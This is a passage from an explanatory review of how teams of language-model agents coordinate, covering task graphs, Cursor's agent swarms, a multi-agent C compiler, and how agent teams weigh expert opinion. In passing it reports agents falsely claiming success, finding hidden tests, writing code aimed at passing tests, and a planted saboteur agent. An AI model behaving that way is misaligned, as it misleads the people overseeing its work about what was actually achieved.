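Assigned teams also wasted messages. In one two-agent run, a Gemini agent finished its own tasks and spent the rest of the project offering help and congratulating its teammate, which still had tasks queued. Mieczkowski and colleagues classed 45% of the replies in that run as wasted. The teammate's queue included independent tasks as well as the chain of dependent ones, so a better assignment would have divided the work more evenly.

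That run shows the *slowest-member problem*, which engineers call the straggler problem. When a team has to combine its work at certain points, everyone waits for whoever finishes last. Large computer systems sometimes give a late task to several machines and use the first result. Similarly, when agents claim their own tasks, a fast agent can take tasks that a slow one hasn't reached.

Self-claiming teams waited less, but the measure of waiting is indirect. It compares the slowest agent's response time in a round with the average, whereas taking over a colleague's tasks helps across several rounds. An agent that only sends a short message also responds quickly, so messages sent instead of work could have narrowed the gap. In any case, saving 1.2 seconds a round didn't make up for the conflicts and extra rounds.

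Teams also used more computation. On highly serial projects, assigned teams on average used 5.83 times as many tokens as one agent to finish 1.13 times as fast. In self-claiming teams, token use rose with team size, but speed did not.

### A plan that cost nothing

The researchers had given the program that assigned the tasks a list of every dependency, and had divided the project into functions, which is often the hard part of a real project. No agent spent time or tokens on planning, and no agent led the assigned teams once they started. The experiment therefore compares having a well-informed plan with having none. It doesn't show whether a manager would do better than a group of equals who had to work out the same plan.

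The result fits the simulation by Raveendran and colleagues, in which a manager with full information outperforms self-selection when all the workers and tasks are available at once. In a fairer test of who should organise the work, one agent would study the project, make the plan and work out the cost, while another team would discuss a plan before anyone wrote code.

Planning need not add much overhead. *SquidAgent* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator plans the job and decides, for each group of independent tasks, whether dividing them is worthwhile. Doing the tasks one after another takes the sum of their lengths. Doing them in parallel takes the length of the longest one, plus the extra work of rediscovering what the orchestrator already knew and making the results fit together. If four tasks need 2,000 tokens each, working alone takes 8,000, so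 splitting them saves time only if the extra work takes less than 6,000.

SquidAgent reduces the first problem by giving each worker a copy of the orchestrator's conversation, and the second by writing shared conventions before the workers start. It measures the work in tokens because language models are bad at predicting how long they will take. It was on average 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over nine tasks, even though it did its own planning.

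Assignment worked well in the twenty-function projects partly because each function had its own file. When the parts overlap, giving each agent its own task is not enough. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave pairs of agents different features to add to the same software. Their success rate was on average 30% lower than when one agent did both tasks alone.

Agents can still fail to coordinate when they work in separate files. Destefanis and Aste gave each of eight agents one step of an eight-step calculation, and all ten teams failed. Nobody had told the agents whether to round after every step or only at the end. They discussed the question in every run but never settled it. The rule concerned the boundary between two agents' steps, so neither agent was responsible for it. A set of shared conventions could have prevented this, but only if whoever wrote it had thought of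 rounding.

### LATTE: a plan the agents can change

A plan made in advance is also of limited use if the team discovers its tasks only as it works. Mieczkowski, Ku and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs*, therefore let agents build and revise the plan themselves. Their system, LATTE (Language Agent Teams for Task Evolution), has a lead, several workers and a shared *task graph*.

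Each point in the graph is a task with an owner and a status, and an arrow from one task to another means the second must wait for the first. The *frontier* is the set of tasks that nobody has started and that no longer have to wait for another task. The system wakes only as many workers as the frontier and the unfinished tasks need. Agents can change the graph in seven ways.

| Operation | Who may use it | Effect |
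|---|---|---|
| Discover | Lead or worker | Adds a task and states what it depends on |
| Assign | Lead | Gives a waiting task to a worker |
| Claim | Worker | Takes a task from the frontier |
| Complete | Worker | Marks the worker's own task as done |
| Release | Lead | Takes a task back so that someone else can do it |
| Close | Lead | Marks a task as done when its worker has not |
| Verify | Lead | Adds a task to check finished work |

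One test project was to find patterns in the records of 400 employees, with no explanation of what the columns meant. The lead might start with a single task, cleaning the data, and assign it to worker 1. While doing it, worker 1 notices that one column looks like salaries and another shows who has left the company, and uses Discover to add a task for each column. Once the data are clean, both tasks join the frontier, and workers 2 and 3 claim one each. If worker 3 does nothing for more than four rounds, the system alerts the lead, who can release the task.

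These rules deal with several of the earlier problems. If three agents claim the same task, the system gives it to the agent whose claim was processed first and tells the other two to choose again. If an agent forgets to mark a task as done, the lead can close it.

### How LATTE compared with other teams

Mieczkowski and colleagues compared LATTE with four other ways of organising five agents. Leader-worker teams had a lead who gave directions by message. In unstructured teams, all five agents had equal standing. In teams with a fixed graph, the lead planned and assigned all the work at the start, and nobody could change the plan or assignments afterwards. The fourth was MetaGPT, a 2023 system with fixed roles in a fixed order: product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester.

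The teams analysed the employee data, repaired eight bugs in a signal-processing library, and extended a text-processing library. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and each combination had ten trials, for a total of 300.

| Average | LATTE | Leader-worker | Unstructured | Fixed graph | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 74% | 58% | 34% |
| Tokens (thousands) | 148 | 379 | 419 | 297 | 397 |
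| Minutes | 3.5 | 5.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 | 11.5 |

LATTE's clearest advantage is that it used about 65% fewer tokens than unstructured teams. Its agents also overwrote one another's work 4.3 times per trial, compared with 35.4 in unstructured teams. Agents in leader-worker teams did so 22.8 times, so having a leader was not enough to prevent it. LATTE was not significantly more accurate (p = 0.16) or faster (p = 0.34) than unstructured teams.

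The comparison with the fixed graph is the most informative about planning. Both kinds of team scored 40% on extending the library, where the agents knew from the start which functions they had to write. On the bugs, which they had to find first, LATTE scored 100% and the fixed graph 44%. This suggests that changing the plan matters most when the team can't see the whole job in advance. But the fixed-graph teams also couldn't claim tasks, reassign a stuck worker's task or add one to repair a failure, so some may have had a good plan but no way to recover when an agent failed to carry out its part.

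MetaGPT's low score is weak evidence against fixed roles. Its developers designed it to write new software from a description, not to debug existing code, and its architect chose where to put files without regard to the file paths the tests used. Newer systems with fixed roles might do much better.

Unlike the self-claiming teams in the earlier experiment, the leader-worker and unstructured teams had no task list. LATTE added a written record, a planning phase, rules for claiming and a lead with special powers all at once, so any of these could account for its lower costs. The lead's title probably contributed little, because Destefanis and Aste found that telling one agent it was the coordinator did not make it a hub for messages or reliably improve success. The agents had found the hidden tests in many of those runs, but the finding held up when the researchers repeated key conditions with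 the tests out of reach.

### Has the cost gone or moved?

Mieczkowski and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the assumption that a system's architect must impose the coordination structure. This conclusion holds for the content of the graph, which is endogenous in the terms of the first section. The agents decided what the tasks were, which depended on which, and, for most tasks, who did them. But the format is exogenous, because the designers chose the seven operations and who could use them, created the lead role, and decided how to settle competing claims.

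Some of the work of self-organisation has therefore moved to the designers. Agents no longer have to negotiate over who claimed a task first, because a rule settles it. The designers had to write that rule only once, whereas an unstructured team repeats the negotiation on every project, so the total work can fall a great deal.

LATTE teams still have to do some coordination. The lead took an average of 14.5 seconds to draw up the first graph and was active in 31% of later rounds. The teams sent 20 messages per trial, compared with 35 in unstructured teams. The lead's extra work was worthwhile compared with using a fixed graph, since LATTE teams finished in about 10 rounds instead of 16.

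In a simulation reported in *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026), 32 simple programs chose tasks from a common pool, and 78% of the completed work repeated something already done. Locks that stopped two programs from working on the same task at once reduced this only to 64%, because a program could still redo a task that another had finished. Adding a shared record of finished tasks reduced it to zero without any leader.

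Those programs always checked the record and obeyed it, which language models may not do. The self-claiming teams in the twenty-function projects also had locks and a shared list, but still interfered with one another. Claude Code has a similar experimental feature, in which a lead assigns tasks from a shared list or teammates claim them. Anthropic warns in its guide, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, that agents sometimes fail to mark tasks as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on them. It also advises users to give each teammate different files, so people still have to divide some of the work themselves.

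Researchers could test whether agents should write the plan by keeping LATTE's graph and rules and changing only whether an outside planner, the lead, or workers with equal powers fill in the graph. They would also need to run one agent alone, which the LATTE experiments did not do. This comparison matters because, on the twenty-function projects, the typical self-claiming team would have finished sooner with only one member working.

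## Two large software builds without and with a hierarchy

Those projects were so small that a badly organised team lost only a few minutes. Two companies have described much larger builds, in which many agents worked on one program for a week or more. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, first tried to build a web browser with a team of equals, but made so little progress that it switched to a hierarchy. In February 2026, Anthropic published an account of sixteen agents that worked without a manager to write a *compiler*, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor.

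The two teams of equals were about the same size, so size can't explain why only one of them worked. The most likely explanation is that the compiler team had a large collection of tests, which split the work into separate problems before any agent had to. But neither project was a controlled experiment, and both companies sell systems of this kind.

### Cursor's four designs

The browser began as a side project of Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor. Lin writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* (2026) that a single agent wrote good code in small pieces but lost track of the whole, and repeatedly reported success when it was far from finished. Lin then had an agent map the dependencies between parts of the job, and manually started other agents on the parts that could run in parallel. This was faster, but the results were not much better, since the agents couldn't communicate or comment on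 the project as a whole.

In the first real team, every agent had the same role. Each agent read a shared file that recorded who was doing what, chose a task and updated the file. An agent had to lock the file before changing it and release the lock afterwards. But agents held locks for too long, forgot to release them, or changed the file without locking it. Even when the locks worked, the agents spent most of their time waiting. Twenty agents did only as much work as one to three would have. A few weeks earlier, Lin had put the figure at two or three in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (2026).

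Lin replaced the lock with a check that let any agent read the file but rejected a write if the file had changed since that agent last read it. This reduced the waiting but revealed that no agent took responsibility for difficult work. Agents chose small, safe changes that were unlikely to conflict with other agents' changes, and the project went for long periods without progress.

The second design had four roles. A planner wrote out the approach, an executor was responsible for carrying it out, workers did the tasks the executor gave them, and a judge decided at the end whether another round was necessary. This solved many of the coordination problems, but each round lasted as long as its slowest worker. Agents that started in the wrong direction also couldn't correct themselves until the next round, because all the planning happened in advance.

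Lin therefore merged the planner into the executor, which could now change its plan at any time and no longer had to wait for every worker. Lin also removed the judge. But the executor began to sleep at random, stop other agents, write code itself, hand out only a few narrow tasks and declare the project complete too early. Lin concluded that it had too many jobs at once: planning, researching, supervising, reviewing, editing, merging and judging.

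The fourth design is a tree. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. When part of the job is large enough, the planner creates a subplanner to take responsibility for that part, and the subplanner can do the same. Workers take single tasks, each on its own copy of the code, and don't communicate with one another. When a worker finishes, it sends one report, including any concerns or unexpected findings, to the planner that requested the task, and the planner can change its plans in response. At every level, the communication links form Leavitt's wheel, with a planner at the centre.

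*Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) shows one of these teams working on CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The team had nine planners and 111 tasks in progress. One planner was responsible for matching style rules to parts of a page, and another for reading the style sheets.

For a time, an *integrator* agent also checked and merged everyone's work. It soon became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers depended on it, so Lin removed it.

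When the agents were free to organise themselves, they produced no hierarchy, and Lin imposed the two roles after the other designs had failed. Lin still suggests that the resulting tree is "emergent behavior", since nobody had explicitly trained the models to work in one. The agents did determine the tree's size and branches, because planners decided how to divide their own part of the project and when to create subplanners. But people helped make the first division. At its peak the project had about 2,000 agents on several machines, and people had split the browser into streams of work, one for each machine.

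### What the browser team produced

The team ran for about a week without human intervention and wrote more than a million lines of code. At its busiest it made about 1,000 *commits*, or saved changes, an hour. These figures are good evidence that the design could keep hundreds of agents busy, but they are little help in judging whether the work was useful.

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, a programmer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to build it and got 34 errors. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reports that none of the last 100 commits they checked compiled cleanly. Cursor then added build instructions, and the programmer Simon Willison got the browser to run. His post, also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026), describes Google's home page and his own blog as legible and mostly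 correct, with obvious faults such as a huge plus sign floating near a button.

The broken commits were partly deliberate. When Lin required every commit to be free of errors, one typo could halt the whole team, because many agents left their own tasks to fix it and got in one another's way. Lin decided to tolerate small errors, assuming some agent would soon fix them. According to Lin, the error rate stayed low and steady, but the program might never be entirely free of errors. A team like this therefore needs a separate, cleaned-up version for release.

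Embedding-shapes later built a browser by directing a single agent for three days. Willison reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (2026) that it displays web pages and has 20,000 lines of code, compared with about 1.6 million in Cursor's browser. The comparison is unfair to Cursor in some ways, because a person steered the single agent throughout and Cursor's agents were also working on an engine for JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. Still, it shows that line count is a poor measure of what a team has achieved.

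### Rebuilding SQLite

In July 2026 Cursor tested a new version of its agent system on SQLite, a database program. The agents had to write their own version of SQLite in the programming language Rust from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor scored the results on millions of database queries that the agents had never seen. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares the new system with the old one when both had the same models and the same amount of time.

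Both versions had planners and workers. The new version added rules and tools to address particular failures. Most of these additions left some decisions to the agents.

| Problem | What Cursor imposed | What the agents decided |
|---|---|---|
| Two planners design the same thing in different ways | Planners make design decisions themselves and must not hand the same question to two branches | How to divide the project |
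| Planners keep undoing each other's changes | Shared design documents, with links to them in the code | What the documents contain |
| Two workers change the same lines | A neutral agent merges the changes | How to combine them |
| Popular files grow too large | No new changes until another agent has split the file | Which files to report |
| Agents avoid changing central code that needs it | Permission to make such changes outside an assigned task, with a comment explaining why | When a change is worthwhile |
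| Later agents have to rediscover what earlier ones learned | A shared "Field Guide" of limited length, which every agent receives at the start | Everything in the guide |

Cursor also built its own version control system, the software that records and combines changes, and added several kinds of reviewer. The merging agent resembles the earlier integrator, except that it receives only conflicting changes, whereas everything had to pass through the integrator. In January, Lin wrote that workers could already handle conflicts themselves, but by July Lin had found that they were bad at it and usually either overwrote the other change or gave up their own.

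After four hours, the new system passed 73% to 85% of the tests, depending on the models, and the old one passed 11% to 77%. All four versions of the new system later reached 100%.

The largest difference was in the runs with Grok 4.5. The old team accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts in just under two hours, at an accelerating rate, before Cursor paused it. The new team had fewer than 1,000 in four hours. One file in the old run was involved in 7,771 conflicts, while the worst file in the new run had 47.

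Most of that fall came from making fewer changes. The old team made 68,000 commits and had slightly more than one conflict per commit. The new team committed at about a seventieth of the pace, or roughly 1,900 commits over four hours if the pace was steady. It had just under 1,000 conflicts, which would be about one for every two commits. Conflicts per commit may therefore have only halved, though they could have fallen further. Making fewer changes was itself an improvement, since the new team scored 80% with them, and Lin believes most of the old team's commits were busywork.

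The finished code supports the same conclusion. The old Grok team spread its work over 54 packages, including three for SQL, the database query language. The new team settled on nine packages early and never added another. When Claude Fable 5 did the planning, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one used 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908.

These results show that having planners and workers isn't enough. In the browser project, Lin had accepted some duplicated work and expected the agents to sort it out. The agents failed to do so on SQLite, a much smaller program with more opportunities for them to collide. The results don't show that a hierarchy is better than a flat team, because both systems were hierarchies. We also can't tell which of the additions helped, since Cursor made them all together.

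Fixed roles let Cursor cut costs by using a different model for each. With GPT-5.5 as both planner and worker, the run cost $10,565, of which $9,373 went on workers. With Claude Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 as worker, it cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers.

### A compiler without a manager

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes a much looser arrangement. He asked sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel, the core of the system, for three families of processor, but it needs an existing compiler for one early step on x86 processors.

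Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and sent finished changes to a shared repository. It claimed a task by adding a text file named after the task to a folder there. Git, the repository's version control program, rejects changes from an agent whose copy is out of date. If two agents claimed the same task, the second therefore had to fetch the latest version. It would then see the first agent's claim and pick another task. After finishing, an agent merged its work with everyone else's and deleted its claim. A script then started a new session with no memory of the last one.

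The agents had no orchestrator, no other channel for messages and no process for setting overall goals. They usually took whatever seemed the most obvious next problem, and when they got stuck they often kept notes on what had failed.

Carlini put most of the effort into the agents' surroundings, especially the tests. Test programs printed only a few lines, so that useless output didn't fill the agents' limited working memory. Because agents would spend hours running tests, there was a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of them. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so it could notice when it had broken something. The samples differed between agents, so that together they covered all the tests without having to discuss how to divide them.

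Towards the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini responded with automatic checks and stricter enforcement, so that new commits couldn't break existing code. Lin had done the opposite, probably because of the pace of work. The compiler's repository has 3,982 commits. Even if all of them date from those two weeks, that is about 12 an hour, compared with 1,000 an hour at the browser team's peak. A check that delays a commit by a few minutes is a minor problem at 12 commits an hour and a serious one at 1,000.

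### How a test divided the Linux kernel

At first the work was easy to share because there were hundreds of independent tests, and each agent could pick a different failing one. Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent took a different real program to compile, such as SQLite or Redis.

This approach stopped working with the kernel, which either works or doesn't, so the agents faced one large failure instead of a list of separate ones. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it in its own way and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one.

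Carlini's solution used GCC, an established C compiler. A new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with Claude's compiler and the rest with GCC. If the kernel worked, the selected files were fine. If it failed, the fault had to be in one of them, and the agent could narrow it down by switching some of those files to GCC and trying again.

A made-up example shows why this let the agents work in parallel. Suppose the kernel has 2,000 files and Claude's compiler miscompiles 20 of them. Compiling the whole kernel with it fails every time, and every agent sees the same failure. If each agent uses it on only 50 random files, about 40% of the selections (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) will include a miscompiled file. When a selection includes just one, the agent can find it in about six rounds of halving. Two agents' selections have only about a 1 in 80 chance of sharing a miscompiled file.

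The test program made the kernel nearly decomposable, in Simon's sense, for finding bugs. Some pairs of files still failed together although each file worked separately, and the agents needed another technique to find those pairs.

This method works only if an existing program already does the job correctly and can take over any part of it. A team writing something new would have to find another way to split a failure into parts.

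### Why one flat team stalled and the other did not

| | Cursor's flat team | Carlini's team |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | 20 | 16 |
| Model | Apparently GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| To claim a task, an agent | edits one file that everyone shares | adds a separate file for that task |
| Claims depend on | agents using the lock properly, and later an automatic check | an automatic check by Git |
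| Product | Web browser | C compiler |
| Main feedback | Rust compiler, web standards, screenshots | Test suites, real programs, comparison with GCC |

The different ways of claiming tasks probably explain the waiting. With one lock on one file, agents had to queue even when they wanted different tasks. Carlini's agents did not hold up the whole team while they worked, and they couldn't forget to follow the procedure, because Git enforced it.

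But claims can't be the whole explanation, since Lin's second version of the shared file worked on much the same principle as Git. A write failed if another agent had written first. The agents spent less time waiting, but they still avoided hard problems.

The models may also have mattered. Carlini found that Opus 4.5, the previous version, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. Perhaps Opus 4.6 would also have done better in Cursor's flat team. Lin complained that Opus 4.5 tended to stop early and take shortcuts, but stopping early did little harm in Carlini's system, where a script immediately started the next session.

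The tests are the best-supported explanation, because progress in the compiler project stopped when they no longer divided the work. This happened when the agents reached the kernel, with the same model, the same way of claiming tasks and still no manager. Progress resumed once a new test divided the work again. This is only one episode, and Carlini also reported it, but it is closer to an experiment than any comparison between the two companies.

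Good tests may also have made the agents' caution harmless. Carlini's agents chose obvious problems, much as Cursor's chose safe ones, but fixing an obvious problem is progress when a project has hundreds of failing tests. Agents building a browser can make many small improvements while none of them works on the difficult part that connects those improvements.

A compiler also has a standard design. Chris Lattner, who has spent much of his career building compilers, examined the project's history for *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) and found that the first major commit set out the basic architecture almost all at once, following the textbook design. Every later agent could see what each part of the program did. Cursor's first simple browser, by contrast, had an architecture that could not be extended into a full browser.

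Cursor has also used a simpler structure for work that was easy to separate. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system* (Lin, Modi and colleagues) describes a run on 235 small programs for Nvidia's AI chips, each with its own measure of speed. One planner shared out the programs, and the entire coordination protocol was a single file containing the output format, rules and tests. The programs ran 38% faster on average than versions optimised by a single agent, and 149 of the 235 were faster.

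### Whether the projects needed a team

Neither company reports what a single agent would have achieved with the same budget. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) makes this comparison on smaller projects, where an agent had to write a whole program or library. One version of the agent worked alone. The other could choose to hand parts of the job to *subagents*, which work in parallel and report back, and it decided how to divide the work.

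On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the pass rate on hidden tests by about 1 to 5 percentage points, at 2.6 to 3.8 times the cost. When both versions had spent the same amount, the single agent scored at least as high.

Subagents helped more on hard tasks, partly because the single agents stopped checking their work too soon. On one of these tasks, rebuilding a database tool, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent passed 47% of the tests, and one with subagents passed 77%. The agents had a working copy of the original tool, and a single agent told to try it out thoroughly before writing any code passed 75%. A newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 88% alone and gained only 2 points from subagents.

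Lin suspects that the tree works mainly because each agent has less to keep in mind, and only secondarily because many agents work at once. Lyu and colleagues found some support for this. On three hard tasks that ran for many hours, a series of single agents that each started with an empty memory made faster early progress than one agent that kept its whole conversation. Carlini's script also restarted agents after every task, so both companies may owe part of their success to fresh starts rather than to how they organised the agents.

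These projects were far smaller than a browser, and subagents had some advantages over a single agent. They split their code into more files, which helped on a task where the single agent had put nearly all of its code in one. How the work is divided among agents also matters. *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026) found that on one benchmark Claude Code's agent teams were the fastest and cheapest option but had the lowest pass rate, 16.3%, which was worse than working in sequence. A system that gave closely connected files to the same agent beat working in sequence on pass rate, speed and cost.

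Commercial interest is another reason for caution. The Decoder, in *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, reports that Cursor's customers can now run fleets of agents, and that SpaceX bought the company behind Cursor for $60 billion. The SQLite runs also advertised Cursor's own Composer model. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits commercially when a build takes 2,000 sessions. However, its product, Claude Code, is less flat than Carlini's prototype. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven coding systems, reports that Claude Code puts work through set phases and limits which tools its subagents can use.

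### Structure in tests and tools

Carlini's team had no manager, but a person imposed a good deal of structure on it. The tests defined the problems, and Git determined which agent had claimed each one. Anthropic's *Claude's C Compiler*, the description published with the code, says that a human guided the work by writing tests but never helped the agents debug. OpenAI describes a similar role for the engineers on a product for which its Codex agents wrote about a million lines of code. The engineers mainly designed environments, specified what they wanted and built feedback loops.

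Tests and tools can therefore do some of a manager's work, and they don't get overloaded as Cursor's executor did. But they are still imposed from outside the group. Carlini let the agents choose only among problems that somebody else had defined.

They also miss problems that don't make a test fail. Agents often wrote code that already existed elsewhere in the program, which breaks nothing, so Carlini told one agent to find and merge the duplicates. He assigned others to speed up the compiler, make the programs it produced more efficient, criticise the design and maintain the documentation. The agents chose which bugs to fix, but a human had to assign the work that no bug would have revealed. Cursor's oversized files had a similar cause, since each agent added a little and none was responsible for the total size.

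Agents that follow tests this closely may also do only what it takes to pass them. Lattner found design choices that seemed meant to pass tests rather than solve the general problem, and concluded that the compiler would not handle code outside its test suite well. The published version passes all 237 standard tests for PostgreSQL, a large database program. The compiler's description still includes a warning not to use it, because nobody has checked that it is correct.

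## Teams left to discuss freely: using expertise and working as a unit

Carlini's agents could run a test to find out whose code worked. A team that can only discuss must judge its members' answers itself, and it should give more weight to the members who know more. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this without a leader or roles. The teams did better than their average member, but much worse than they could have done by following the right member.

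In the standard set-up, four agents first answered separately. They then shared their answers and discussed them for four rounds, speaking in random order, and every agent could read the whole discussion. Each agent then gave a final answer, and the majority's answer became the team's. The researchers imposed the timetable and the vote but left the agents to decide whom to believe.

### One expert among four

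Three of the tasks came from experiments on human teams. In two, the agents ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, they ranked four candidates for student president. A team's error was the sum of the distances between where it ranked each item and the item's correct place. A random ranking of 15 items has an average error of about 75.

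The researchers made one agent an expert by giving it specialists' reasoning about every item, or all the hidden facts about the candidates. The models were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024. The researchers told some teams who the expert was. On the survival tasks, they instructed these teams to start from the expert's complete ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid compromising or averaging.

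| Average error | Expert alone | Team with one expert, not named | Team with one expert, named | Team of four experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon crash | 15.0 | 25.1 | 25.4 | 16.2 |
| Yacht fire | 21.4 | 31.8 | 30.6 | 19.1 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 6.1 | 4.6 | 1.8 |

Naming the expert helped in the election task but made almost no difference in the other two, so identifying the expert was not the teams' main problem. Discussion itself was not the main problem either, since teams of four experts did about as well as one expert alone. Pappu and colleagues contrast these results with earlier experiments in which human teams matched their best member once they knew who it was.

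In other teams, each agent held a different part of the expert information. Even when the agents knew who held which part, their average errors were 17% to 110% larger than those of a single agent with all the information, though the 17% figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is a harder test, because no member of the team had all the information. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) cites a similar gap on a test called HiddenBench, in which groups with divided information answered 30.1% of questions correctly and a single agent with all of it answered 80.7% correctly.

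### How a compromise loses the right answer

One moon team disagreed about where to rank a portable heating unit. The expert wanted to keep it low on the list because the crash was on the sunlit side and spacesuits control their own temperature. Another agent called these points valid but proposed moving the unit up to 8th place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues call this *integrative compromise*, in which agents treat the expert's view as one opinion to balance against the others. The alternative is *epistemic deference*, in which they adopt the expert's view because the expert knows more.

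Suppose the unit belongs in 13th place. The expert puts it there, and the other three put it 5th. If the team takes the average, it ends up at

(13 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 4 = 7

The team now ranks the unit six places too high, although its expert had placed it correctly. If the rest of the expert's list was also correct, moving the unit up pushes six other items down one place each, so the total error is 12 instead of 0.

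The same arithmetic shows why a larger team might do worse. The average is 9 with one other member, four places out, and falls to 6 with seven others, seven places out. Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight. The gap between team and expert grew with team size on all three tasks, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.59. Each team had only one expert, so the larger teams had a smaller share of experts. The result therefore shows the harm from adding members who know less, and a team of eight experts might have done well.

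Adding a weaker member isn't always a mistake. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) describes the effect with a number *s*, which measures how well a team selects among its members' answers. A team with *s* = 0 does no better than its average answer, and one with *s* = 1 always picks the best. The change in quality from adding a member is

*s* × (change in the best answer) + (1 − *s*) × (change in the average answer)

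If a new member raises the quality of the best answer by 2 points and lowers the average by 4, the team gains only if *s* is above two-thirds. A team that compromises has a low *s*, so it should stay small.

Pappu and colleagues tested whether compromise was the problem by having Gemini 3.0 Pro label each turn in 30 conversations per task. Two people checked 50 of the conversations and agreed with 94% of the labels. In the moon and election tasks, teams whose non-experts compromised more had larger gaps (correlations of 0.55 and 0.69), and teams whose non-experts deferred more had smaller ones (−0.44 and −0.68). Teams also did worse when the expert gave in. There was no significant pattern in the yacht task.

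These correlations don't show that compromise caused the errors, because a team that started with more disagreement would probably both compromise more and make more errors. Pappu and colleagues suspect that models compromise because companies train them to be agreeable, but they did not compare trained models with untrained ones. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) points to a more specific trigger: a model gave way to other agents' arguments on 36% of questions, and on 81% when the message ended with a line claiming that the agents agreed. A lone expert facing three colleagues who agree is in much the same position.

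### When different models know different things

The other tests used standard sets of hard questions and teams of four different models, some much stronger than others. For each question, the researchers treated a model that had answered correctly as the expert, so the expert changed from question to question.

| Correct answers (%) | Vote without discussion | Discussion, expert not named | Discussion, expert named | Best single model | At least one member right |
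|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 83 | 86 | 86 | 86.5 | 91.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 73 | 76 | 83 | 78 | 88.8 |
| SimpleQA | 44 | 51 | 60 | 52 | 62.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14 | 28 | 36 | 29 | 47.5 |
| MATH-500 | 61 | 63 | 75 | 73.5 | 79 |

The last column gives the score of a team that always followed a member with the right answer. Teams that weren't told which member was the expert fell 6.3% to 41.1% short of that score, and teams that were told fell 3.7% to 24.2% short.

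The last column sets a very demanding standard. On four-option questions such as those in GPQA, at least one of four agents guessing at random would be correct 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴), and no discussion could reveal which one. Teams that were told who their expert was beat the best single model on four of the five tests, but the comparison was unfair because the researchers had used the answer key to choose the expert.

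The fairest comparison is between teams without that hint and the best single model. The teams were within 2 points of that model on four tests and 10.5 points behind it on MATH-500. They beat a simple vote on every test and doubled the vote's score on Humanity's Last Exam. Discussion therefore brought the teams' scores closer to those of their stronger members, but a user who knew which model was best could have done at least as well by asking only that model.

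### Protection against a saboteur

Pappu and colleagues also gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team fail. In both survival tasks, the teams did almost as well as before. Averaging would explain this too. If three members correctly put an item in 5th place and a saboteur puts it 13th, the average is 7, so the team is two places out instead of the eight it would be if it adopted the saboteur's ranking.

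If this explanation is right, a team that learns to follow its expert may also become easier to mislead, because a saboteur could pose as the expert. But Pappu and colleagues ran each version of the test only three times, and no team had both a saboteur and an expert. The agents may also have ignored the worst possible ranking because it was absurd. If so, using expertise better would not necessarily make them more vulnerable.

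### What discussion adds

Later studies suggest that discussion helps mainly when the members differ. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of one model debate, and compared them with copies that reconsidered their answers alone for the same number of rounds. With three small models, debate was only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The debating copies were also unanimously wrong more often than those that reconsidered alone, by 3.1 to 7.4 points. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) likewise found that copies did better correcting themselves alone than in unguided debate.

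A unanimous answer after a debate is weaker evidence than it looks. Batra and colleagues estimated how many independent voters a group of three was worth:

*n* = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the agents' successes and failures. A group of three counts as three voters if its agents err independently (ρ = 0), and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents initially disagreed, debating groups counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds, and groups whose agents reconsidered alone counted as 1.70 to 2.10.

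Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, found a clearer benefit when three different models exchanged short messages until they agreed. When the models estimated the number of disks in a jar from a photograph, their agreed answers had about 16% less error than the average of their first estimates. Discussion also improved on averaging in 31 of 44 predictions about the 2026 football World Cup. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussing the disks.

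The best single model still beat the mixed group in three of the four areas that Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tested. But Google's model was best at the disk and football tasks, and Anthropic's was best at judging research papers, so a user could not have relied on one model for every area. A mixed team is useful when nobody knows in advance which model will do best.

### Giving expertise more weight

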